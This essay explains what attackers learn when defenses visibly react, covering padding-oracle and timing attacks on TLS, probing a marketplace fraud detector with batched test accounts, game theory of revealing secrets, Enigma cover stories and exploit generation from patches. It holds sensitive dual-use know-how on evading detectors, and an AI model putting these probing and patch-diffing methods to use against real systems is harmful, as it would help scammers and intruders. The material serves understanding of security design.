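# What attackers learn when a defense visibly changes

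## How a defender's response tells an attacker what was caught

Many defenses react to attacks. A mail provider adds a filter rule after a wave of spam, a game company bans a cheater's account, a software maker fixes a flaw that someone has been exploiting, and an AI company retrains a model after users find a way around its refusals. Each reaction closes something off, but attackers can often see it, and those who do learn something about how the defense works.

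If a defender detects an attacker's attempt, it may respond with an update, such as a block, a ban, a patch, a new rule, or a retrained model. The attacker observes the update, or notices that none came, and plans the next attempt accordingly. A *probe* is an attempt made at least partly to learn how the defense reacts. A *visible update* is a change the attacker can observe, directly or through its effects, and an *adaptive attacker* changes method in response to such updates. Attackers can also learn without planning to, as an ordinary spammer does when messages stop arriving.

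An update can reveal information through its content, such as the changed code, rule or model. Anyone who has a program from before and after a repair can compare the two versions to look for the flaw, a practice known as patch diffing. An attacker can also learn from the fact that a change happened, when it happened, and which attempts it hit. Suppose someone runs fifty fake accounts on a social network, and twelve of them share a profile picture. Those twelve disappear and the other thirty-eight stay up. Without any announcement from the network or access to the detector's code, the operator can reasonably guess that the picture led to the removals. If the twelve disappeared within a minute of posting, the operator can also guess that software removed them without human review. Whatever the thirty-eight accounts that remain have in common is probably safe to keep using.

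Encrypted databases can also leak information through their history of updates, even though encryption hides the records themselves. *DP-Sync* (2021) introduces the term "update pattern leakage" for this problem and uses a randomized schedule to decide when the owner uploads new data, so that the history reveals little about any one record. This remedy only partly applies to bans, because delaying a ban lets the attacker continue, while delaying an upload leaves the database slightly out of date for a while.

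*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) draws a related distinction between two ways of guarding a house. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but the fall reveals where the pit is, and companions then walk around it. A hidden camera can film many trespassers without their noticing, at least until the owner publishes the pictures. Bans, blocks and patches are like the pit. Detection on its own is more like the camera, but a defender who acts on what the camera recorded partly reveals where it is.

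### The padding oracle

Cryptography is an unusually clear case of learning from reactions, because one can measure how much each reaction reveals. In security, an *oracle* is any system whose answers to chosen inputs reveal a secret. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) showed that a server that reveals only whether a message is well formed can serve as an oracle for the message's entire contents.

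The setting is TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, together with its predecessor SSL and some relatives. These protocols could encrypt a message in blocks, using a method called cipher block chaining, or CBC. With a modern cipher a block holds 16 bytes, and each byte has 256 possible values. Messages rarely fill the last block exactly, so the sender adds padding in a fixed format: one byte of value 1, or two bytes of value 2, or three of value 3, and so on. (TLS counts from zero instead, which makes no difference to the idea.)

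To decrypt a block, the receiver runs the cipher backwards on it with the secret key, then combines the result, byte by byte, with the previous encrypted block using exclusive-or, written ⊕. Exclusive-or undoes itself, so if a ⊕ b = c, then a = b ⊕ c.

The weak point is that preceding block. It travels over the network in plain sight, and an attacker who has intercepted the traffic can put any other block in its place. The attack goes like this:

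1. The attacker takes the block to be read and places a forged block in front of it. Call the last byte of the forged block r. Running the cipher backwards on the target block gives an output whose last byte, x, the attacker does not know.
2. The server computes x ⊕ r and checks the padding. For one of the 256 values of r the result is 1, which is valid padding, and the server reacts differently.
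3. The attacker now knows that x = r ⊕ 1. Combining x with the byte that really stood in the preceding block gives the last byte of the original message.
4. The attacker adjusts r so that the last byte comes out as 2, then tries values for the byte before it until the server accepts the padding 2, 2. The same procedure works backwards through the block.

(Now and then the server accepts a forged block because it happens to end in 2, 2 or some longer valid pattern. Changing a neighbouring byte and sending the block again exposes the coincidence.)

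Each byte takes 256/2 = 128 attempts on average, so a block of 16 bytes takes about 16 × 128 = 2,048 requests. Guessing the whole block at once would mean choosing among 256¹⁶ possibilities, roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸. The attacker guesses one position at a time, which makes the work linear instead of exponential, as the cryptographer Steven Bellovin explained in an email that Blaze (2003) quoted and answered in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*. Blaze had used the same trick against master-keyed locks, and he pointed to a still older attack that guessed passwords on the Tenex operating system character by character. A yes-or-no reaction carries very little information, but it becomes dangerous when the attacker can use it to test a small piece of the secret, as when a spammer tests a filter word by word.

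How well the attack worked in 2002 depended on what servers did after an error. WTLS, the version of TLS for mobile phones, was ideal for the attacker because servers sent padding errors as unencrypted warnings and continued the session. In ordinary TLS, a padding error ended the session, and the attacker had to start again with a new key. Vaudenay called this a "bomb oracle" because one wrong guess destroys it. In IPsec, another encryption protocol, the receiver discarded the bad message and logged the error without replying. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still learn one bit of information from this silence, or from the later activity of whoever audits the log.

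### Identical errors, different times

Early TLS had one error code for bad padding and another for a failed authentication check, which detects whether anyone has altered the message. To hide which check had failed, OpenSSL, a widely used implementation, sent the same code in both cases from version 0.9.6d. In 2003, *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel*, by Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues, showed that attackers could still tell the two cases apart by response time. The server ran the authentication check only if the padding was good, so it took longer to reject those messages. With forged messages of the maximum length, response times averaged about 23.6 milliseconds for good padding and 21.6 for bad. The paper also noted that the difference was easier to see in the repaired version of OpenSSL than in earlier ones.

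Since every error still ended the session, Canvel and colleagues chose a secret that came back by itself. The mail program Outlook Express logged in again every few minutes, once for each folder, and kept doing so despite the errors. With a dictionary of likely passwords, they calculated, 166 sessions gave an even chance of recovering an eight-character password, and they put the time for a typical setting at under an hour. (They did have to force the server to offer only CBC encryption, because Outlook preferred something else.)

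The next repair was written into the TLS 1.2 standard, *RFC 5246* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008). It required a single error code and essentially equal processing time, and advised servers to run the authentication check even on badly padded messages. Dierks and Rescorla acknowledged that "a small timing channel" would remain, but wrote that it was believed to be too small to exploit. Five years later, AlFardan and Paterson exploited it in *Lucky Thirteen*. On a companion page, they explained that their attack relies on detecting one extra step of a hash computation, which takes a few hundred clock cycles. In an easier version of the task, telling apart two messages of their own choosing, they were right 75.6% of the time with a single timing measurement, 95.1% with 16, and every time with 128. Adding random delays to the server's work was "surprisingly ineffective" because an attacker can average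 them out by taking more samples.

This was a laboratory result, with the attacker on the same local network as the server. Reading a full block of TLS traffic would have taken about 2²³ (8.4 million) sessions. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that this would take 64 hours, but did not carry it out. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2013) described the attack as closer to theoretical than practical against ordinary TLS, and as borderline practical against DTLS, a variant that tolerates errors. Closing the gap was still hard. OpenSSL's repair took about 500 new lines of code, and in 2016 it emerged that the repair had introduced another padding oracle.

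The problem came from the order in which TLS authenticated and encrypted messages. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) points out that authentication should come after encryption, but TLS authenticated first, so a server had to process the padding before it could know whether a message was genuine. A server that can check authenticity first rejects every forgery without processing the padding. Removing the step on which the server's two reactions differ would have been simpler than making them look alike, which took more than a decade of repairs.

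### One detector, eight features

A defense update is a messier signal than an error message because it may come late, be wrong, or change the secret the attacker is after. A small example shows how each of these affects the attacker's task.

Suppose an online marketplace detects a certain scam by one of eight features, such as the photograph, the price, the hour of posting or the seller's email domain, and bans any seller whose listing has that feature. The scammer knows the eight candidates but not which one the detector uses. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, so if all eight candidates are equally likely, the scammer's uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets*, by Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, defines leakage as initial uncertainty minus revised uncertainty, so at most three bits can leak here.

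If every response is visible and correct, a scammer can find which of eight features triggers a ban in three tests. The scammer first posts a listing with only features 1 to 4 disguised. If the listing stays up, the telltale feature is among those four, and if the marketplace bans the seller, it is among the other four. The second test narrows the four candidates to two, and the third identifies the feature.

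Now let 20% of the responses be wrong at random, because some scams slip past and some sellers lose their accounts over an unrelated complaint. *Noisy binary search* is the standard name for this problem, and *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) treats it as the task of sending the answer through an unreliable channel. With error rate p, each response carries 1 − H(p) bits, where

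H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.2, H is about 0.72, which leaves about 0.28 bits per response. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), a search among n possibilities needs about log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) queries on average, and a good strategy can achieve this. The marketplace search therefore needs about 3/0.28, or roughly eleven, tests.

Eleven is best read as a floor. The formula describes large searches, and the bound in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) has an additional term that grows with the confidence the searcher wants. At 20% noise and a 1% tolerance for error, that term adds about eleven more. Cruder methods show the same trade. A scammer who runs each of the three tests once and believes the results names the right feature only 51% of the time (0.8³). Running each test five times and going with the majority takes fifteen listings and raises the figure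 to 84%. So this much noise makes the lesson several times more expensive, and an attacker with enough accounts can still buy it. (All this assumes that the errors are independent. If the detector made the same mistake about the same kind of listing every time, repeating the test would not help.)

Delay does less than one might expect. If the marketplace issues its bans once a week, three tests in succession take three weeks, since the scammer needs each result before designing the next test. But the scammer can fix all three tests in advance and run them from three accounts at once:

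| Account | Features it disguises | Outcome if the detector keys on feature 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7, 8 | survives |
| B | 3, 4, 7, 8 | banned |
| C | 2, 4, 6, 8 | survives |

Each of the eight features produces a different pattern of bans, so the scammer learns all three bits from a single weekly batch. The fifteen-listing version for noisy responses also fits into one week. Delaying the bans postpones the first results but doesn't reduce how much the scammer learns from them.

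The scammer would learn less if the marketplace broke the match between responses and probes, but this is hard to do. Even if the scammer can see only how many of the three accounts survived, and not which, the count still provides about 1.8 bits. A scammer who expects this can instead run one account of type A, two of type B and four of type C, so that the number of survivors, from zero to seven, again identifies the feature exactly. The marketplace would have to hide the outcome altogether or mix it with enough other changes that the scammer cannot tell what caused what. Such mixing is part of the appeal of ban waves in online games, where a company bans many accounts at once, some time after detecting each.

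The cost of each probe also matters. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a Princeton blog post on Swire's later work, reports his view that secrecy helps little when an attacker can probe a system cheaply, and makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless. For example, a scammer who can open accounts for free can easily use fifteen as tests, but this takes significant money and time if each account needs a new phone number and a month of normal trading first.

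So far the telltale feature has stayed the same. Swire's homeowner could also fill in some pits between attacks and dig new ones at unpredictable spots, so that every attack is like a first attack. A marketplace that picked a new feature at random each week would defeat the scammer who tests one thing at a time, and the results from the batch of three accounts would already be out of date. The randomness is essential. Mardziel and colleagues found that changing a secret frequently can *increase* leakage if the changes follow an order an observer can work out. But real detectors can seldom switch features at random, because some features separate scams from honest sales much better than others.

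The padding error did nothing to protect the server, so designers could hide it without losing any protection. Delaying a ban, however, leaves users exposed. A marketplace that bans within a minute stops the listing, but the scammer may work out which feature gave it away by the end of the afternoon. If the marketplace waits a week, it lets seven days of scams through, and the scammer may still work out the feature afterward. For any defense that protects by responding, a quick response is worthwhile only if the added protection outweighs what the attacker learns. That depends on how much harm each day of waiting does, how much effort or money a probe takes, and whether the attacker can change the feature and still run the scam.

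## The game theory of using a secret that its use gives away

Whenever the marketplace that hunts for scams uses what it knows, it reveals some of that knowledge to scammers. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the mathematics of this dilemma in the 1960s, in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) traces the whole theory of repeated games with incomplete information to those reports, which came out as a book only in 1995.

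In their model, two players play the same game many times. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Before the first round, chance picks one of several versions of the game. The *informed player* learns which version it is, while the other player knows only the odds. After each round both players see both moves but not necessarily the score, so the uninformed player has to learn about the version by watching the informed player's moves.

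### A detector that works on one of two channels

Suppose an attacker smuggles data out of a company through channel A or channel B, and the defender's detector works on only one of them. The two are equally likely to be the one where it works, and only the defender knows which it is. Each round, the attacker uses one channel and the defender inspects one. The defender scores a catch if both choose the channel where the detector works. The catches are silent, like the pictures from Swire's hidden camera, so the attacker sees where the defender looked but not what the detector found. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) introduces the theory with three examples, one of which is this game without the smuggling story.

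In a single round, the defender should inspect the working channel. The attacker doesn't know which channel that is and picks it half the time, so the catch rate is 1/2. But the attacker sees the inspection and uses the other channel from then on, so a defender who inspects the working channel every round expects half a catch over 100 rounds.

The alternative is *non-revealing play*, which means acting in a way that does not depend on the secret. The defender tosses a fair coin each round to decide which channel to check. The defender checks the working channel half the time, and the attacker, who has learned nothing, uses it half the time, so the defender catches the attacker in about 25 of every 100 rounds. In a long contest, no strategy does noticeably better. A defender who did not know which channel worked could toss the same coin and catch just as much, so this particular secret has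 no value to the defender in the long run.

In a short contest, the secret helps if the defender uses it late. With two rounds, a defender who acts on the secret both times makes 1/2 a catch in total, on average. Tossing a coin in the first round and acting on the secret in the second raises the average to 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, the best possible. With ten rounds, a defender who tosses a coin for nine and acts on the secret in the last averages 2.75 catches, against 0.5 for one who acts on it from the start.

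### When revealing costs nothing

In a version of the game with losses instead of catches, a company has two servers, and only the company knows which one has a flaw that lets intruders in. Each round, the company keeps its valuable files on one server and the attacker tries to break into one. The company loses a point if both choose the flawed server.

The company can use the sound server forever and lose nothing. The attacker soon works out which server has the flaw, but there is nothing on it to steal. If the company instead hid its knowledge by choosing a server by coin toss, it would lose 1/4 of a point per round, the same figure as in the detector game but with the opposite sign.

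The two games differ in whether the defense depends on the attacker's ignorance. A detector on one channel does, because it catches people only if they keep using that channel. The sound server protects the files whatever the attacker believes. A software hole that stays closed once its maker knows of it fits the server game, provided that it closes on every machine.

### When a lottery is best

In Renault's remaining example, revealing everything and revealing nothing are both poor choices. The payoffs are contrived, but a story helps. A guard dog stands behind either the north gate or the south gate, with equal odds, and only the defender knows which. Each round the defender posts a patrol on the north or south side. The attacker can try either gate or climb the fence, and the defender gains the following:

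| Attacker tries | Dog at the north gate | Dog at the south gate |
|---|---|---|
| North gate | 4 | 0 |
| South gate | 0 | 4 |
| Fence | 2 if the patrol is north, −2 if south | 2 if the patrol is south, −2 if north |

If the patrol always stands on the dog's side, the attacker walks through the other gate and the defender gains 0. If the defender places the patrol by coin toss, the attacker climbs the fence every time, and the defender's gains and losses average out to 0 again.

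The defender's best plan is to choose the patrol's position at random before the first round and never move it. The patrol goes on the dog's side with probability 3/4 and on the other side with probability 1/4. An attacker who sees the patrol in the north concludes that the dog is there with probability 3/4. The defender then gains 3 on average if the attacker tries the north gate, 1 if the attacker tries the south gate, and (3/4 × 2) − (1/4 × 2) = 1 if the attacker tries the fence. By giving the attacker a hint that is usually true, the defender gains at least 1 per round on average.

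### The theorem and its error term

One formula covers all three games. Let p be the probability the attacker assigns to the first version of the game being true, in which A is the working channel, the first server has the flaw, or the dog is in the north. Let u(p) be the average payoff the defender can secure by non-revealing play against an attacker with that estimate.

| Game | u(p) | Reveal all | Reveal nothing | Best in the long run |
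|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | p(1 − p) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two servers | −p(1 − p) | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Gates and fence | the smallest of 4p, 4 − 4p, and the gap between 4p and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(The last three columns are for even odds, p = 1/2.) Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the long game is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u, written cav u. A concave function's graph never falls below a straight line between two of its points. The graph of cav u has the shape of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u. In the detector game, u is an arch and the string follows it, so the defender should hide. With the servers, u dips between two endpoints of height 0, and the string runs straight from one end to the other, which corresponds to revealing everything. For the gates and fence, u has two peaks of height 1, at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, with a dip to 0 between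 them. The string runs straight between the peaks, and the lottery moves the attacker's estimate from 1/2 to either 1/4 or 3/4.

The defender can always reach cav u, because a suitable lottery can move the attacker's estimate from p to any set of values that average to p. Renault calls this the splitting lemma. The defender can't do better in the long run because the attacker's estimate can move only a limited amount. The expected value of a rational observer's estimate tomorrow equals its value today, so the expected squares of all its future changes add up to at most p(1 − p). Every round in which the defender's move depends on the secret uses up some of that total. Eventually almost none is left, and the defender then plays in a nearly non-revealing way, intentionally or not.

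The same argument limits what a secret can add in a contest of n rounds. If M is the largest payoff in size and p₁, p₂, ... are the initial odds of the different versions, the average value is at most

cav u(p) + M × [√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂)) + ...] / √n.

For the detector game at even odds, this bound is 1/4 + 1/√n. The defender can average at most 0.35 catches per round over 100 rounds, and at most 0.26 over 10,000. The bound is loose for short games. At n = 1 it allows 1.25 catches, when the true value is 1/2. Over n rounds, the bonus from the secret is at most √n catches, on top of a baseline of n/4. Renault also shows that the average value never rises as the contest gets longer. A defender who expects to meet an attacker once should therefore make full use of the secret, while one who expects thousands of meetings should plan around cav u and treat the bonus as minor.

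Attackers don't need to update probabilities, which would require knowing the defender's strategy. Renault describes an alternative method that Elon Kohlberg devised in 1975. In the detector game, the attacker tracks, for each of channels A and B, the share of rounds that would have been catches if that channel were the working one. When either share rises above 1/4, the attacker favors the channel with the lower share. This holds both shares to about 1/4 in the long run, whatever the defender does.

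### Waiting for a better occasion

In these games every round has the same stakes, but in practice the stakes vary. The same fraud rule might stop a hundred-dollar scam today or a million-dollar one next spring. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should use a resource that works by surprise, such as a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon. Using it risks exposing it, but waiting is also risky because the other side may find the spy or change the code in the meantime.

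Axelrod proposes using the resource only when the stakes reach a certain threshold. He illustrates this with a dice game in which each roll sets the stakes of a new occasion and waiting costs money. A player who acts on any roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, while waiting for a six loses $3 on average. The threshold rule is optimal for the article's model, but Axelrod notes that it need not be for a broader class of models in which one period's conditions affect the next.

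Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. They describe a resource by two probabilities. *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now. *Persistence*, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone. Let w be the discount factor, so that a dollar next year is worth w dollars today, let T be the threshold, and let G(T) be the average gain on the occasions when the stakes s reach it. The value V of the resource is then

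V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV,

and solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

Take stakes that are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 each year, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. Axelrod and Iliev calculate these values:

| Use when the stakes are at least | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the resource | 5.47 | 5.75 | 5.77 | 5.43 | 4.58 | 2.94 |

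The best threshold is 3. Acting now brings s + wSV and waiting brings wPV, so the owner should act when s is greater than w(P − S)V. Here that is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1. The difference P − S measures how much using the secret damages it. If stealth rises to 0.7, the same calculation gives 0.85, and the owner should use the resource every year. If stealth stays at 0.4 but the stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, there is more to save the resource for, so the owner should wait for stakes of 8 or more, which occur in half of all years.

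Axelrod and Iliev apply this to several cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz, relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so its persistence was probably low. Its stealth was good, since it escaped detection for 17 months. Both traits favor early use. China's halt of rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain, had the opposite traits. China controlled 97% of world exports and could probably have kept that hold for years, but using it openly led Japan, the United States and others to invest in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for higher stakes. However, they estimated stealth and persistence after the fact, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

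Detection rules also have stealth and persistence. A rule's stealth is the chance that it still works next month if the company uses it for bans today, and its persistence is the chance that it still works next month if the company only watches. A rule that depends on something scammers change every few weeks has low persistence, so the company may as well use it at once. A rule based on a habit that scammers don't know they have is worth saving for something serious. Pay-television companies weigh similar factors when deciding how soon to disable a stolen key.

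Opponents who are saving their best resources look harmless until the stakes reach the threshold. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions when the stakes are high. He and Iliev repeat the warning for computer networks, arguing that what a defender sees in quiet years is a bad guide to how vulnerable it is.

The model leaves out the opponent's reasoning. P and S are fixed numbers, but in the detector game the secret's value depends on what the attacker infers from each move. Axelrod and Iliev list a more interactive treatment as future work.

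### Enigma

During the Second World War the Allies read much of the radio traffic that German forces encrypted with the Enigma machine. They called the resulting intelligence Ultra. It was useful only if commanders acted on it, but too many well-aimed attacks might have led the Germans to change the cipher.

One remedy was to give the enemy another explanation for an attack. Iconic Machines' *Enigma*, an unsigned online history, describes the classic method. When Ultra gave the position of a Mediterranean convoy, the Allies first sent an aircraft or a submarine where the enemy would see it, and attacked afterward. There is better evidence of how closely people checked that attacks matched their explanations. After two Axis convoys bound for Benghazi were sunk in November 1941, Churchill worried about a naval signal from Malta that gave convoy details. According to the International Churchill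 Society (2013), Stewart Menzies, who ran the secret intelligence service, reassured him that the signal was based on an aircraft sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded with our Most Secret information."

A reconnaissance flight makes the attack look like one that could have happened without the secret. The German navy still noticed that something was wrong, and it investigated more than once. After the British captured the submarine U-570 in 1941, the German staff concluded that decrypting the cipher would take laborious trial and error, "with little probability of success," as the Naval Submarine League recounts. London was reading messages in that cipher by the following afternoon. Ratcliff's *Search for Security* found that several of the navy's investigations used flawed methods, dismissed rather obvious signs, and blamed Allied agents and, above all, superior radar.

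Historians' accounts differ on how seriously the Germans took the danger in 1943, when an agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading U-boat messages. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, says that little action followed. *DER FALL WICHER*, a study from the US National Security Agency, describes a security crisis that led to many changes in the Enigma machine and its use. By 1944, on this account, the Germans acted as if they knew that the Allies were reading Enigma, but they suspected betrayal or stolen keys. They did not make the right repair even when their suspicion was correct, because spies or radar could explain a run of lost submarines as well as codebreaking could. Investigators' preference for those explanations helped the cover stories a good deal, so Enigma is weaker evidence that such stories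 would work against a more careful opponent.

The Germans had the same problem, because their navy was reading some Allied convoy messages. Its intelligence bulletin warned readers that if the enemy learned where the reports came from, he would change his ciphers and undo months or years of work. Urgent reports could be sent to ships only in exceptional cases, and had to be reworded with no mention of the source. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a report by OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking section, judges that if the Germans had followed these rules more carefully, the Americans might never have been able to prove that the source existed.

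The best-known story about protecting Ultra is probably false. On 14 November 1940, 515 German bombers attacked Coventry and destroyed a third of its buildings, and some writers have claimed that Churchill knew in advance and let it happen to keep the secret. GCER's *Oh what a tangled web we weave…* (2013), from a Georgetown University newsletter, uses the raid to illustrate the "use it and lose it" property of information, but notes that the claim is disputed. *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?* (2020) traces the claim to a 1974 assertion that Ultra gave five hours' warning of an attack on Coventry. It quotes a rebuttal that Ultra gave notice of a large raid and of the radio signals that would precede it, and "made no further contribution." Axelrod had already cited two historians against the story in 1979. A less dramatic effect of secrecy has better support. Teaching History with 100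 Objects' *Enigma cipher machine* reports that intelligence went unused when no cover story was ready in time.

### When the assumptions fail

What the attacker can see matters enormously. In the detector game the attacker saw inspections but not catches, and the long-run catch rate was 1/4. If the attacker could see neither, the defender could inspect the working channel every round and catch 1/2 forever. But suppose the attacker notices every catch, as a banned cheater does. The attacker can then stay on one channel until the first catch, move to the other, and be safe from then on. However the defender plays, the detector yields at most one catch in total and a long-run rate of 0. (One catch may be plenty if it puts the attacker in prison. It achieves little if the attacker can open another account.)

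Renault reports that the theorem still holds after this change. The value is still cav u, but play is now non-revealing when everything the attacker observes, including catches, has the same probability in every version of the game. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) proves the result in a different way. Cover flights apply this principle by changing what the enemy sees, so the defender can use the secret more without revealing more.

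Noisy observation also helps the informed side, as it helped the marketplace whose bans were sometimes wrong. In *Dynamic Deception*, Anderson and Smith (2013) combine noise with impatience, which Aumann and Maschler also left out. The rival sees the informed player's activity with random noise of variance σ², and the informed player discounts the future at a rate r, which includes the chance that the game ends. M is the most effort the informed player can exert at any moment. Behavior depends on a single number, rσ²/M. When it is large, the informed player uses the secret as fully as in a one-shot game. When it is small, the informed player holds back while the rival is unsure and exerts full effort once the rival is sufficiently convinced of something false. Anderson and Smith also let the informed player give up some payoff to add noise, as armies do with diversions before an invasion.

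Hiding in noise can create a detectable pattern. *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models a predator that approaches its prey under the cover of ordinary forest sounds. When the forest is safe, each sound is independent of the last, but a predator's movements produce streaks that become more likely to continue the longer they last. The prey can listen for these streaks, just as a German investigator might have counted lucky sightings.

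Most defenders face many attackers, who may or may not share what they learn. If they don't, each newcomer starts from even odds, and a defender who acts on the secret every time catches half of them on their first attempt. If they all read the same forum, the defender is in effect playing one opponent with a long memory. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, studies a sequence of opponents who each play only briefly. If they observe past moves perfectly, the value is still cav u. If they observe them imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes do strictly better than against a single long-lived opponent. Intuitively, this is because a passing attacker has no reason to use an attempt to learn something that would help only later attackers. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) considers players in several games at once,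 where a move in one game can give away information that matters in another.

Interests are rarely in complete opposition either. If an attacker who leaves channel A gives up instead of switching to B, the defender should announce that A has a detector. Renault describes equilibria of non-zero-sum games in which the informed player gives a signal, possibly chosen by lottery, and both players then follow an agreed pattern of play, with punishment for anyone who departs from it. Such an equilibrium always exists when only one side has a secret, though this was not proved for more than two versions of the game until 1995. Another paper with the same title as Renault's, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, identifies a class of games, including one about sharing a pie with a cherry on it, in which immediate, full disclosure can achieve nearly everything that any equilibrium can.

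The secret in Aumann and Maschler's model never changes. *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides* (2012) belongs to a line of work in which the secret changes by a random process whose next step depends only on the present state. In a version of the detector game with this feature, the working channel switches with probability c before each round, where c is at most 1/2, and the defender always learns of the switch. A defender who inspects the working channel every time reveals where it was, so the attacker's best reply is to use the other one. The attacker is then caught only when the detector has just moved, which gives a catch rate of c. Choosing which channel to inspect by coin toss still gives a catch rate of 1/4. When c is above 1/4, the defender therefore catches more by always inspecting the working channel than by hiding which one it is.

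## Software patches that point to the flaw they fix

A patch permanently fixes a flaw on every machine that installs it, so attackers who then learn where the flaw was can do no harm with that knowledge on those machines. But machines install patches at different times, and an attacker can study a fix as soon as it becomes visible, then attack the machines that still run the old version. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on a given machine. Security researchers call a flaw that is already public an *N-day*, after the number of days since its disclosure. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

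### Comparing the two versions

To begin patch diffing, an attacker needs both versions of the software, which are usually easy to get. The attacker already has the old one, and the maker gives the new one to every customer. Open-source projects publish each change to their source code, the program text that people write and read. Commercial software mostly arrives as binary code, the machine instructions compiled from the source, which are much harder to read.

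The attacker then matches functions, the small routines that make up a program. Build tools rearrange binary code even where the logic is unchanged, so a plain comparison would show differences everywhere. Specialized tools pair each old function with its new counterpart by what it does and set aside the pairs whose logic is unchanged. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) points out that software makers tend to change as little as they can when they fix a flaw. Few pairs are therefore left to examine.

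A patch often adds a new check on the program's input. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues give a small example in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). A program reads a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and sets aside that many bytes of memory. It stores numbers in 32 bits, so they run up to 4,294,967,295 and then start again from zero. For the three largest inputs, the sum wraps around to 0 or 2. The program then sets aside almost no memory, and the data it writes next can spill into memory used for something else. The patch adds one line, which stops the program unless the sum is larger than the input.

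The last step is to work out which inputs the new line rejects. The sum is smaller than the input only when the addition wraps around, which happens for three inputs out of 4.3 billion. Someone who has found the new line can work out all three by hand, while random testing would need more than a billion attempts on average to hit one.

*Patch Wednesday* (Dahan, 2025) describes how researchers at the internet company Akamai and elsewhere analyze the updates that Microsoft releases on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. They have to guess which file contains the flaw, separate the security fix from routine changes, and trace how an outsider's input could reach the changed code, which can take weeks. Microsoft sometimes puts a fix behind a switch so that it can turn the fix off if it causes trouble. This makes the search easier because the program then contains both the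 old and new code, with a switch that selects between them.

Defenders also compare patches with the old software to find the flaws they fix. Errata Security's author used to write attack signatures for an intrusion-prevention product. When the discoverers of the Windows flaw that the Blaster worm exploited refused to publish details, the author's team compared the patch with the old version, built its own demonstration of the flaw, and used it to write signatures.

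### Exploits from patches in 2008

Brumley and colleagues wanted to know whether a computer could get from the two versions to an attack without human help. If P is the old program and P′ the patched one, the task is to find an input that makes P do something unsafe but leaves P′ safe. Their system took a check that the patch had added and wrote a logical formula for everything an input must satisfy to reach that check and fail it. In the example, the formula for even inputs is

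input is even, and s = input + 2 (mod 2³²), and s ≤ input.

A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then proposed an input. The system ran the old program on that input and watched for unsafe behavior. This last test filters out changes that don't affect what the program does, such as replacing the check i > 10 with i − 1 > 9.

In a real program, an input may reach the new check by thousands of paths, so Brumley and colleagues tried three ways of building the formula. One followed the path of a single recorded run. Another covered all paths to the check at once. A hybrid followed the recorded run as far as the flawed function and covered all paths inside it. The recorded run was enough for three of their five Microsoft programs, and covering all paths for two. The hybrid worked for four, and every program fell to at least one method. These are the times, in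 seconds, for the fastest method in each case:

| Component | What the generated input did | Comparing versions | Generating the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory routine reachable through Internet Explorer | Crashed the browser, or took control after repeated tries | 372 | 6 |
| Filter in Microsoft's web server | Read files in protected folders | 17 | 12 |
| Network driver | Froze the whole computer | 157 | 29 |
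| Windows graphics system | Crashed the program, or took control after repeated tries | 109 | 10 |
| PNG image reader | Crashed the program, or took control after repeated tries | 27 | 104 |

The slowest case took a little over six minutes, and the fastest took under half a minute. Brumley and colleagues knew of no public exploit for three of the flaws, those in the web server filter, the network driver and the image reader.

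Brumley and colleagues warned that when a patch is distributed gradually, the first people to receive it could attack most of the others before they have a chance to download it. Windows Update staggered its downloads to avoid network congestion, and about 24 hours passed before 80% of the machines had even checked for a new patch. The Slammer worm had already shown that an attack could reach most vulnerable machines within minutes. The researchers concluded that defenders should treat anyone who has a patch as if they also had an exploit.

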